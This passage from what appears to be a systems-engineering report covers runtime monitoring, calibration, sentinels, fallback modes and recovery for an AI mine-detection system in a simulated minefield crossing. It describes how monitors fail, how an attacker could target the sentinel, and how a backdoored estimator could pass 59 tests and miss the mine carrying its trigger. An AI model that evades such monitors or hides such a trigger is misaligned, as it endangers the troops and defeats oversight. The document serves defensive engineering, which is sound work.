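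Corrupting the images reversed the ranking. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image check rejected every one of them. The internal check caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. An image check is therefore useful for severe disturbances, even though it is nearly useless for finding ordinary mistakes.

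### Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction

The estimator's own score is the easiest signal to obtain. The planner could record any "clear" verdict scored below 0.9 as "unknown". This rule makes sense only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts scored 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

Engineers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions with similar confidence scores, find the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports an error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night for DETR, a transformer-based detector. Detectors from the YOLO family had low errors in all conditions, so a buyer has good reason to ask for this figure before choosing a network.

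The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs z by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing which class ranks highest. Engineers choose T using held-out data, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the method assumes these data come from the same distribution as the data in service. A T chosen using data from dry soil could leave the estimator overconfident in a swamp.

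Even when a classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated on known classes, they are not a reliable way to detect unknown ones. A score reflects uncertainty about which known class fits best, and an unknown object can fit one of them very well. In tests by Li and colleagues, monitors based on such scores, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

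Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a range with a known error rate. Suppose a network estimates the drone's height. Engineers collect n = 99 new calibration cases with known heights and sort the network's errors by size. For 90% coverage they take the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. If it is 0.4 metres, they report every later estimate as plus or minus 0.4 metres, and the range will contain the true height at least 90% of the time. The method works for any network, but it assumes that later cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, roughly that they come from the same conditions.

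A monitor can then raise an alarm when the range includes an unsafe value. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a safety override that triggers when the worst predicted path within the range would break a rule. It also describes widening the range to allow for changed conditions, but engineers then have to assume a limit on the size of the change.

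The same idea can set the threshold above which a detector reports an object. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose the highest threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images, and α is the permitted miss rate. With 99 images and a permitted rate of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects during calibration. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated a road-scene detector on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The system also has to identify the current conditions, and their camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

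How badly the guarantee fails is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks so that their prediction sets would include the right answer 90% of the time, then tested them on data from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected distribution shift on all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to how far coverage fell. The worst failures occurred in models that depended heavily on a single input, though this dependence was a much weaker warning sign for neural networks. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), all five kidney-disease models fell below 30% coverage, against a 90% target, on data from a different group of patients.

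The minefield team should treat a conformal guarantee as void once conditions leave the calibration range, even if the component still seems to be working.

### Agreement with another sensor or a physical law

A network can give a wrong output a high confidence score, so it helps to compare the output with something the network did not produce, such as another sensor's reading or a prediction from physics. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second cannot move 40 metres in two seconds, so a position report that implies it did is wrong, however high its confidence score.

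The monitor computes the residual, r = |measured value − predicted value|. To avoid reacting to a single noisy reading, it can wait until r exceeds a threshold in a set share of recent readings. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses checks of this kind. Any large residual puts the car into a degraded mode. An emergency stop requires a critical residual from one essential sensor, or from satellite navigation and laser ranging at the same time. It is sensible to require more evidence for a more drastic response. In the minefield, one alarm could change a location to "unknown", while abandoning the crossing might require alarms from two different sensors.

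Disagreement between sensors shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests identifying it by predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion. If the camera data differ more from the prediction than the radar data do, the camera is more likely to be at fault. The paper offers this method only as an optional extension. The method would also be weaker against a slow deception, which could corrupt the earlier frames too.

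The bigger problem is false agreement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes cases in which redundant sensors offer little protection:

- The same conditions degrade several sensors at once.
- A software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines them.
- The alignment between sensors is off, although each one appears healthy.

Misalignment could kill someone in the minefield. If the vehicle's position is off by one location, it may clear the sixth while the planner records the seventh as cleared. The drone and the vehicle would then seem to agree about the seventh location, which only the drone had examined.

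### Checking the effect of an action

An effect monitor checks whether an action achieved what the planner intended. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), each action has a list of expected effects. After "pick up the cup", for example, the robot should be holding the cup. The system checks each effect by querying a vision model about the camera image. If an effect is missing, the system corrects its record of the world and makes a new plan. In the minefield, a check like this could catch the clearing tool that jams while the vehicle reports success.

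A monitor that relies on visible effects would not help with an order to advance onto an undetected mine, because the first visible effect of that order is an explosion. For such actions, the monitor has to predict the danger before the robot acts. One approach uses a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop, often based partly on the robot's planned actions. *ReAP* (2026) estimates the risk of a robot's proposed actions before the robot carries them out.

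*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a general form for such monitors. The monitor takes a window w of recent observations and actions, computes a score f(w) for how far they depart from normal, and raises an alarm when f(w) > λ. Engineers set λ from successful runs, which can limit false alarms but gives no limit on missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a limit on misses would require data from failures. Its method raises an alarm only if an observation-based predictor and an action-based predictor both give a warning, which reduces false alarms but can miss more failures.

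Results in simulation can be a poor guide to performance on a real machine. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor separated failures from successes perfectly on one set of simulated tasks. In a cup task on a real robot, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures and raised one false alarm. It caught all six failures at the second cup but missed the four at the first, because those four attempts stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

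Each kind of monitor misses different failures, so it makes sense to use several. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combined fast checks for inconsistent behaviour with checks on task progress, and found that this allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor. However, false alarms also add up when any one monitor can stop the system, as the runway results show.

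### The time budget

An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late. The condition to meet is

detection time + decision time + switching time < time from hazard to loss

Suppose a soldier walking at one metre per second comes within blast range of a missed mine 15 metres before reaching it, so the hazard takes 15 seconds to become a loss. The drone takes a picture every two seconds, and the monitor needs two alarms in a row. In the worst case, the monitor can detect nothing until the soldier comes within range.

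| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first affected picture | 2 seconds |
| Wait for the second | 2 seconds |
| Process the picture | 0.5 seconds |
| The operator decides to halt | 6 seconds |
| The order arrives and the troops stop | 3 seconds |
| **Total** | **13.5 seconds** |

The limit of 5 seconds in R-2 is based on the detection time of 4.5 seconds. The whole response finishes with 1.5 seconds to spare. If the team required a third alarm to reduce false alarms, the response would take 15.5 seconds and the soldier would reach the mine. The same time budget applies to SERC's sentinels, which combine the monitor and the switch.

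The operator takes the largest share of the time, so an automatic halt would save more time than a faster monitor. The team can also double the time available, to 30 seconds, by halving the walking speed. Similarly, the National Academies recommend that when a vehicle cannot identify an object ahead, it should slow down and move closer to give its sensors a better view.

Monitors also differ in when they can start. An input check can run while the drone surveys the ground, long before the troops arrive, but an effect check has to wait for the action. Computing time also matters for faster machines. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), world-model monitors were the slowest method tested, though still fast enough for the experiment's two-armed robot. A car moving at 30 metres per second might need faster checks, because at nine checks per second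 it would travel more than three metres between them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that old sensor data can also delay detection, so detection time should be measured from when the condition arises, not from when the monitor receives the data.

Early alarms warrant some scepticism. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) recommends judging a monitor by when its alarms come relative to the decisive event. In the robot study with the cups, one monitor was quicker than another on two sets of simulated tasks, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the failure had begun, compared with 7% to 21% for the slower one. Some of these early alarms may have been real forecasts, but others may have been false alarms in runs that happened to fail later.

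### The monitor's own hazards

Analysts should model the monitor, like any other safeguard, as a controller in the control structure, with its alarm as the command, and ask the four questions of step three about that alarm.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-7: The monitor raises no alarm when the estimator is outside its envelope and the troops depend on its verdicts | H-1 |
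| Given | UCA-8: The monitor raises an alarm when the estimator is working normally and time is short | H-3 |
| Too late | UCA-9: The monitor raises an alarm when the troops can no longer stop before the mine | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-10: The monitor cancels its alarm after one good picture while fog remains | H-1 |

Any monitor can fail, but a learned one can also fail because of how it was trained. The infrared system that Crombie and Byrne analysed has monitors on its network's input and output, and both need their own training and tuning. A monitor trained on the same dry-soil pictures as the estimator may have the same weakness in swamps. The National Academies point out that a system might use computer vision to check for fog, so that errors in the vision component cause errors in determining whether the system is inside its operating envelope. They add that estimates of a novelty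 detector's error rate assume that the novelties collected for testing resemble those it will encounter later, and nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems with simple rules. They can verify a check that the aircraft is on its approach path, unlike a network's learned representation of normal images. Run-time assurance, a design approach that pairs a learned component with a verifiable safety monitor, normally forbids the monitor from using learned outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that the limited performance of verifiable monitors has become a major bottleneck, and derive conditions under which a monitor can use learned outputs while keeping its safety guarantee.

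A cautious version for the minefield would let a "mined" verdict from the estimator close a location but, under R-1, would not let a "clear" verdict open one on its own. False "mined" verdicts could still use up the available time, so UCA-8 would remain. A second learned monitor watching the first would have the same problem, so the chain has to end in a check that engineers can verify, such as a rule that keeps troops out of any location the vehicle has not covered.

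## Limiting the harm and restoring the mission

When the monitor detects that the estimator has left its operating envelope, the system can ignore the estimator's output, slow down, prompt a person for input or stop. Engineers have to choose among these responses before the mission, because the time budget for a walking soldier had only 1.5 seconds to spare.

### The sentinel and its fallback modes

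SERC's designs use a sentinel, which Standard and Beling define as the function that monitors a system and reconfigures it using whichever fallback modes are available. They expect the sentinel to be far more secure than the system it protects.

The idea grew out of work at the University of Virginia that began in 2011. The university's *Systems and Mission Aware Cyber Security* describes a prototype that guards the surveillance equipment on an uncrewed aircraft. The sentinel in Beling, Horowitz and colleagues' *System-Aware Cybersecurity* (2016) looks for illogical behaviour in the control system, such as a camera that turns away from its target without an order, and reports it to the operators. Cost is one reason to build a separate sentinel. A sentinel typically has many more security features than a team could afford to put into the whole system, according to SERC's *System Aware Cybersecurity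 A Multi-Sentinel Scheme To Protect a Weapons Research Lab*.

For the minefield, a sentinel might select from these illustrative modes. In all of them, the troops enter only ground that the vehicle has covered.

| Mode | What the system does | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The estimator's verdicts guide the choice of route | Drone, camera, estimator, vehicle |
| Expert | The human expert judges the pictures instead | Drone, camera, expert, vehicle |
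| Vehicle only | The vehicle clears the shortest route without any predictions | Vehicle |
| Hold | The troops stop on cleared ground | Radio |
| Withdraw | The troops walk back along the cleared road | Radio, an accurate map |

The last column matters most. When the camera lens is dirty, for example, the sentinel has to skip the expert mode.

Fallback modes also take time. If the vehicle needs ten minutes to clear each mine and one location in four is mined, the shortest ten-location route holds 2.5 mines on average and takes 25 minutes to clear. A route that the estimator judges clear, on the terrain where it performs best, holds about 0.14 mines and takes under two minutes. A mission that might have to switch to the vehicle alone therefore needs roughly 24 spare minutes when it starts. Without them, switching to the fallback mode causes H-3, too little time left to cross.

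*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends fallback behaviour that is specified in advance, bounded and cautious by default. This is good advice, but which action is cautious depends on where the system is. Holding on cleared ground is safe for a few minutes, but holding too long leads to hazard H-4, troops stuck in the minefield. A drone in the air can't just stop.

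The sentinel is also an attractive target because it can override everything else. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, describes a pilot's worry that an attacker might target the monitoring system and lead the pilot into counterproductive decisions. One protection is to allow the sentinel only to select a mode from the list. An attacker who took control of it could then waste time or suppress an alarm, but could not order the troops onto uncleared ground.

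### A verified controller in reserve

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to fast machines. A learned controller does the driving, and a much simpler controller, which engineers have verified, stands ready to take over. At each check, the system goes through three steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst state that this command could produce before the next check.
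3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over now.

Suppose the ground vehicle must never cross the edge of its permitted area, and the simple controller only brakes. The vehicle needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the longest delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.8 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 3.2 + 4, or 7.2 metres. A monitor that waited until the vehicle was 5 metres from the edge would hand over to a perfectly good controller and still let the vehicle cross the line by 2.2 metres. On mud that halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 11.2 metres.

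The safety argument does not depend on how the learned controller works. The vehicle would still stop in time even if the controller were badly trained or contained a backdoor. This is useful because nobody can test for every hidden trigger. The National Academies similarly suggest monitors that check AI components for degraded performance while they run and respond appropriately.

The argument needs a rule that the monitor can check with trustworthy measurements, such as position and speed if nobody has falsified them. The monitor can't check "Do not step on an undetected mine", because no sensor reports undetected mines. In the minefield, run-time assurance can keep the vehicle inside its area and the troops on covered ground, but it can't make the estimator's outputs correct. It also tends to intervene too often, since a monitor designed for worst-case mud will stop the vehicle early on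 dry ground as well.

### Contracts that cover broken assumptions

An ordinary design contract between two parts of a system has an assumption and a guarantee. For example, the guarantee might be that the estimator will find 95% of mines, and the assumption that the soil is dry and the air is clear. The guarantee no longer applies in fog. A resilience contract also specifies what each part must do when the assumption fails, or when the system can't determine whether it holds.

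It is usually uncertain whether a picture comes from outside the estimator's envelope, so the contract can tie actions to the probability that it does. In the earlier example, 2% of pictures came from outside the envelope. One alarm raised the probability to 28%, and a second, independent alarm raised it to 88%. The contract might require the planner to mark a location "unknown" above 10% and the sentinel to stop using the estimator above 50%. One alarm would then lead the vehicle to make a single check, and a second would change the mode.

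The thresholds are reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If false alarms tend to repeat, as with the harmless puddle, two alarms justify a probability of only 38%, and the system should not have changed mode. If an enemy chooses the conditions, the starting figure of 2% is meaningless. A written contract is still worth having because writing it forces the buyer and the supplier to agree on what happens outside the envelope. An engineer can attach the contract to the estimator's block in the system model and link each clause to a test.

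### Limits on what a component may command

Zero trust already limits the estimator to sending a location, a verdict and a score. The planner also needs limits, because its commands move people and machines. A separate, ordinary program can reject any route outside the permitted area and any speed above the limit. It can also require evidence from two sources before allowing an irreversible command.

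Permissions can also expire. If "declare road clear" lasts 60 seconds unless the planner renews it, a crashed planner or a jammed radio makes the troops halt instead of leaving the declaration in force indefinitely (UCA-6). The team has to decide where the troops may halt, because an expiry in the wrong place produces UCA-5, the withdrawal of a declaration from a road that is still clear.

Limits between components matter as much as limits on commands. Hershey, Daniel and Miller (2019), in *Cyber Resilience for Navy Tactical Platforms*, describe a failure on a US warship in 1997 that involved no attack. A crew member typed a zero into a database field, and the attempted division by zero brought down every machine on the network, leaving the ship without propulsion. They recommend self-contained modules that communicate only through specified interfaces, with "weak links" between them that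 break before a failure can spread.

Containment is also measurable. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) injects 23 kinds of fault into a language-model system with six components, with and without each protective pattern. It records how many components each failure reaches and what percentage of simultaneous requests it affects. A buyer could require a limit on either number.

### Why a second detector helps less than expected

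Adding a second detector may limit the harm from a bad one. If two detectors each miss 20% of mines, and the system accepts a "mined" result from either, it misses a mine only when both detectors do. If their errors are independent, that happens for 4% of mines (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose half of each detector's failures have a common cause, such as deep mud that hides a mine from both. This cause alone hides c = 10% of mines. For each detector to miss 20% overall, it must also miss q = 1/9 of the rest on its own. Both detectors then miss

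c + (1 − c) q² = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)²

or about 11%, nearly three times the independent figure.

| Arrangement | Mines missed if errors are independent | Mines missed if half the failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 20% |
| Two, either can report a mine | 4% | 11% |
| Three, any can report a mine | 0.8% | 10% |
| Three, majority vote | 10% | 13% |
| Two, both must report a mine | 36% | 29% |

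A third detector hardly helps when the failures are shared, because the mud blocks it too. Reducing the proportion of shared failures works better. If only a tenth of the failures had a common cause, two detectors would miss about 5%.

The voting rule also has to suit the hazard. Accepting a report from either detector reduces missed mines but adds false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clear ground and their errors are independent, the pair raises one on almost 10%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms but misses more mines than a single detector would.

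In *Cyber-Physical Security Through Resiliency*, Fleming, Elks and colleagues (2020) recommend diverse redundancy, which means duplicating a function with components that don't share a weakness. Their example is a reconnaissance drone that looks for fires. Spare flight controllers protect the drone if one controller breaks, but not if a supplier has hidden the same malicious code in all of them, so the team recommends buying each controller from a different supplier. For navigation, they suggest pairing satellite positioning with an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own motion.

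Using different suppliers may give less protection for learned components, since two companies can train on the same public pictures. Using sensors that work on different physical principles is safer. A metal detector and a camera still share some failures, but mud on the lens affects only the camera.

Fleming and colleagues also describe "verifiable voting", in which simple, well-protected components check an output against each other. Designing the voting scheme and securing it against attack may cost more than the spare parts. Another pattern, configuration hopping, moves control at random among redundant units so that an attacker can't tell which one to target. It helps little against fog, which affects whichever unit is in control.

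### Three sensors on a survey vessel

A trial at sea shows the value of diverse sensors and the trouble with shared paths. For *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) collected data with an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England. Three networks detected other vessels in camera images, on radar, and in the position reports that ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS).

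The system then checked whether the sensors agreed that a vessel was there, whether its positions matched, and whether its reported size fitted its radar echo. An AIS report of an oil tanker fails the last check if the radar shows something the size of a buoy. Each check k adds a fixed amount δₖ to the network's confidence score C₀ if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails:

C = C₀ + Σₖ sₖ δₖ, with sₖ = +1 or −1

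The system keeps the result between 0 and 1 and shows it to the remote operator without blocking anything.

Walter and colleagues measured the mean squared error of these scores, for which 0 is perfect.

| Condition | Networks alone | With cross-checks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | −29% |
| Altered pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | −35% |
| Patch that fools the camera network | 0.25 | 0.00 | −100% |
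| One spoofed radar or AIS signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | −100% |
| Three spoofed signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | −20% |
| Five spoofed signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | −29% |

The cross-checks stopped every attack on a single source, but helped much less against several false signals that could support one another. The altered pixels were probably effective for a similar reason. The system combined all three displays into one image before the networks examined it, so an attacker who altered that image could deceive the radar and AIS networks together. Compressing the image worked better against this attack, with an error of 0.20, but its results varied more and it can erase small, distant vessels.

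The attacks in these experiments all created vessels that weren't there. Walter and colleagues think the method might also help when an attacker hides a real object, but they didn't test that, and they left out poisoned training data. In the minefield, the deadly attack is one that hides a mine. A check that lowers confidence whenever the other sensors detect nothing could make things worse, because it would lower confidence in a plastic mine that only the camera can see. The checks also nearly tripled the average processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, which hardly matters for a slow vessel but would use some of a faster machine's time budget.

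### Twenty-one ways to share the work

People are the other common form of redundancy, and they fail differently from networks. In *Designing Human-AI Architectural Robustness to Inherently Brittle AI*, an article in INCOSE's June 2026 issue, Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber simulated 21 ways for people and AI to share the work of crossing a minefield. They combined seven ways of judging whether a road is mined with three ways of choosing another road when the first looks unsafe.

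| Arrangement | Who judges the road | Effect of larger maps |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | The person | Risk rose clearly |
| AI only | The AI | Steady |
| Human-AI team | The person on grass and rock, the AI elsewhere | Fairly steady |
| Human approver | The AI; the person accepts its answer or redoes the task | Risk rose clearly |
| AI along the loop | The person, passing doubtful cases to the AI | Much less sensitive |
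| Human along the loop | The AI, passing doubtful cases to the person | Much less sensitive |
| AI on the loop | Both; if they disagree, the AI wins only if it is at least 5% more confident | Much less sensitive |

There were three ways to choose a road. The AI could pick the one with the shortest expected travel time, or a person could weigh safety against progress. Under "executive command", the AI chose, but it accepted less risk after hitting a mine and more when the crossing took twice as long as expected.

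The simulated vehicle needed 20 minutes for a straight road and 28 for a diagonal one. Hitting a mine cost 60 minutes but destroyed nothing. Singh and Szajnfarber ran each environment 5,000 times, with these assumed accuracies:

| Terrain | Human | AI | Higher midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 70–85% | 55–75% | Human, by 12.5 points |
| Grassy | 75–85% | 65–75% | Human, by 10 points |
| Wooded | 65–75% | 55–75% | Human, by 5 points |
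| Swampy | 65–70% | 60–70% | Human, by 2.5 points |
| Sandy | 70–80% | 80–85% | AI, by 7.5 points |

The fatigue model lowered the bottom of the human range by 0.3 points and the top by 0.2 with every decision, up to a combined limit of 35 points. A person reaches that limit after 70 decisions. By then, the range on rocky ground has fallen from 70–85% to 49–71%, so its bottom is no better than a coin toss. In the model, tired people also became more likely to accept the AI's answer.

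The scale test used maps from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 points, with mines on a quarter of the roads. The arrangements hit similar numbers of mines on small maps, but human approval did badly on large ones. Fatigue made the approver accept more doubtful answers and judge less accurately when redoing the task. This is a serious warning, since human approval of every output is probably the safeguard that organisations promise most often.

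In the second test, Singh and Szajnfarber replaced the mixed map with a single type of terrain and compared all 210 pairs of arrangements to see whether the change affected the two members of a pair differently. On sand, travel times diverged in 77% of pairs and mine strikes in 70%, compared with 25% and 18% in woodland. The most stable arrangements were "human only" and "AI along the loop", while "human approver" and "human along the loop" were the most sensitive. A stable arrangement was not necessarily the fastest or safest, and the best arrangement for one terrain was often not the best for another.

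The human-AI team assigned woods and swamps to the AI, which is puzzling because the assumed accuracies favour the person there, at least before fatigue sets in. The AI is clearly more accurate only on sand. It is also faster, which may justify the choice, but a different division of terrain might have changed the team's ranking.

The simulation is not enough evidence for an army to decide which arrangement to buy, because no people took part, the accuracies are assumptions, and the decline of human approval follows partly from the fatigue built into the model. The simulation also generously assumes that the person and the AI both know exactly how accurate they are, that a person is always available, and that fatigue never slows anyone down. The finding that the arrangement itself changes how a system responds to new conditions should still apply outside the simulation. Changing the arrangement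 is also usually easier than retraining a network, so a team could prepare several arrangements as fallback modes and switch when the terrain changes.

### What the six teams built

The teams in the Trusted AI Challenge had to rely on such measures because they couldn't change their detectors. Purdue University's system chose between people and AI with a multi-armed bandit, a strategy that mostly repeats the choice that has worked best so far but sometimes tries the others. It came to favour people on rocky and swampy ground and AI on sandy and wooded ground. Singh and Szajnfarber's team rule differs by assigning swamps to the AI, so a project should measure which performs better on each terrain, using its own detector and experts.

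The University of Virginia, one of the top-scoring teams, trained a planner by reinforcement learning and monitored it with two simple measures: the share of the vehicle's moves into locations where detection accuracy was below 50%, and the average predicted accuracy of the scanned locations around the vehicle. An operator can read both measures even though the planner itself is opaque. The 50% limit looks too lenient, though. The lowest accuracy in the competition's first grid was 56%, so the first measure would have counted none of the near-useless locations there.

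Old Dominion University showed operators a confidence score, adjusted for terrain, before the system acted. Stevens Institute of Technology tested its design in thousands of random scenarios, found it more efficient and resilient than people working alone, and kept logs so operators could review each decision. Virginia Tech added procedures for repairing trust after a failure, which few design processes cover.

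Seven judges scored the teams' papers and presentations on 12 criteria, from the use of design patterns to how well the design adapted to damage. The ranking therefore reflects expert opinion of the engineering, and doesn't show which system would have lost the fewest soldiers. INCOSE's account of the challenge sensibly concludes that a team can build a more trustworthy system around a detector it can't improve.

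### From a safe state back to service

Engineers know more about switching to a fallback mode than about returning from one. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026) examines what happens between a drop in an AI-enabled system's performance and a re-engineered solution, and finds that research and defence guidance largely leave this question open. It lists what to plan and test, including detection of the drop, diagnosis of its cause, operator readiness and retesting. The project's report, SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), demonstrates the approach on a simulated minefield with reduced visibility, where it led to fewer mine encounters than the degraded model did. That is a low bar, since halting would also do better than a degraded model.

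The first job is to keep the system in a safe state. Hershey and colleagues propose a procedure for ships' computers modelled on the drills for fire and flooding. The crew puts the ship in a safe condition, warns the people affected, isolates the faulty system, stops the problem from spreading, and prepares the system for recovery. In the minefield example, the troops would stop on cleared ground and the planner would stop accepting verdicts.

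The planner's map also needs correcting, because it still contains the estimator's old mistakes. If the alarm came at 10:40, and the vehicle last confirmed one of the estimator's verdicts at 10:15, the planner should change every unconfirmed verdict since 10:15 to "unknown". It can do this only if the map records the source and time of each entry.

Next, somebody has to find the cause. A few quick tests can narrow it down:

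- The operator runs stored pictures with known answers through the estimator. Wrong answers suggest that the software or the network has changed.
- The drone photographs a marker board. A poor picture points to the lens, the camera or the weather.
- The operator compares the verdicts with what the vehicle found. Errors confined to one terrain suggest a gap in the training data.

The right repair depends on the cause. If the cause is fog, it is enough to wait for it to clear, but a faulty update has to be rolled back to an earlier version. Hershey and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted "gold" copy on board and restoring each part separately, so that the crew doesn't lose the parts that still work. For a learned component, the copy must include the monitor's reference data, thresholds and image-processing settings as well as the network, because they all have to match. A distance monitor,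 for example, compares each picture with features that one particular version of the network produced, so its alarms become meaningless if someone restores the network but not the reference data.

Rolling back to an earlier version can't fix a weakness in swamps if every version has had it. Fixing it takes new pictures and retraining, which is rarely possible during a mission, and the buyer may have no right to do it. Retraining can also make the estimator worse on dry soil while improving it in swamps. The retest therefore has to cover the old conditions as well as the one in which the estimator failed, and the hazard analysis needs to be reviewed.

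The estimator should regain authority in stages. At first it can run in shadow mode, in which the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. The vehicle-only mode is ideal for this, because each mine the vehicle finds also tests the estimator. Next, the system might close a location after a "mined" verdict. Only later would the estimator guide the choice of route, beginning with the terrain where it performs best.

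The estimator must find 59 mines in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one location in four has a mine, the vehicle would have to cover about 236 locations, but the minefield has only 100. A single crossing therefore can't restore full trust in an estimator that failed for unknown reasons. If fog caused the failure and has since cleared, the team can also rely on the earlier test results and needs much less new evidence.

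The conditions for returning to normal mode should be stricter than those for leaving it. If the sentinel leaves after two alarms and returns after one good picture, patchy fog will make it switch back and forth (UCA-10). Requiring ten minutes of good pictures before it returns would prevent most of this switching.

### When the cause was an attack

After an attack, the troops still hold and the planner still ignores the estimator, but several normally sensible recovery actions become risky.

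Resetting a computer destroys evidence of how the intruder got in, so the crew should copy the logs and memory first if it has time. Resetting also leaves the intruder's route open. If an attacker came through the maintenance laptop, restoring the estimator from a gold copy and reconnecting the laptop restarts the attack. Hershey and colleagues warn designers to expect an adversary with a lasting presence in one or more subsystems.

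If the supplier's training data contained a backdoor, every version has it, including the gold copy, so rollback won't remove it. Retraining on pictures from the mission is also dangerous, because the enemy may have arranged the scene to influence what they show.

Shadow mode also loses most of its value, because a backdoored estimator can find 59 mines in a row and miss the sixtieth, which carries the trigger. No number of ordinary successes rules this out, so the team should replace the component with one from a different origin or keep its authority permanently low.

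The attacker has also seen the fallback mode and may try to force the system into it again, so that mode has to be good enough to finish the mission, or at least to get everyone out.

### Handing over to someone out of practice

Many fallback modes end with a person taking over, and that person gets less practice as the automation improves. If the estimator fails in one crossing out of 200 and an operator supervises 20 crossings a year, the operator will face a real failure about once in ten years.

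The handover also suddenly increases the expert's workload. An expert who normally reviews five alarms might have to judge all 100 locations. In Singh and Szajnfarber's fatigue model, that expert would reach the exhaustion limit with 30 locations left to judge.

People may not recognise that they should take over. INCOSE's account of the challenge cites an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed an unreliable robot guide and ignored clearly marked exits. An alarm that shows only "low confidence" is unlikely to stop operators from trusting a system too much. The alarm should show which verdicts are in doubt, what the system has already done, and how long the current mode remains safe.

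*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* proposes that the system hand control back to the operator as soon as connectivity or confidence returns. That is probably too soon for an operator who has been out of contact for 20 minutes. The system should first show the operator what has changed, and stay in its cautious mode until the operator accepts control.

Staffing plans can also fail from a common cause. Suppose 100 driverless cars each need remote help 2% of the time. If the requests were independent, six operators would be enough more than 99% of the time. But Singh and Szajnfarber point to the power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, which stalled many of Waymo's driverless cars at once. No affordable team of operators can assist half a fleet at the same time, so each car needs a fallback mode that is safe without human help.

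Regular practice is the best remedy for lost skill. Hershey and colleagues want ships' standard drills to include cyber failures, with equipment that can simulate a failure while normal processing continues in the background. They also want manual backups for steering, power and other essentials. The minefield team could similarly have the expert judge a few locations unaided on every crossing and compare the answers with what the vehicle finds. This would keep the expert in practice and replace the assumed human accuracies with measured ones.

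## Testing whether the system is resilient

The minefield system now has a monitor, a sentinel and several fallback modes, but none of them has to respond to anything on an ordinary crossing. A hundred successful crossings in clear air would give the team almost no evidence about whether the sentinel can switch modes in time.

Standard and Beling argue that resilience testers must deliberately introduce adversity that could harm the system, then measure how it performs and what happens as a result. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, add that testers must consider whether people have to act for the system to recover. For example, if a fallback mode depends on an operator noticing an alarm, the test has to include the operator.

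*Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems* (Beling, McDermott and colleagues, 2021) calls resilience a dynamic property, unlike assurance, which concerns the system as built. A reviewer can confirm from the design that the estimator has no link to the radio, but can't learn from it how quickly a tired operator will react to fog.

### Loss scenarios as test cases

The loss scenarios already give the team a list of problems to introduce in tests, because each one describes a chain of causes that the system should interrupt. For example, the scenario "estimator reports mined ground as clear" led to test T-1, in which a tester feeds in false "clear" verdicts and checks the planner's map.

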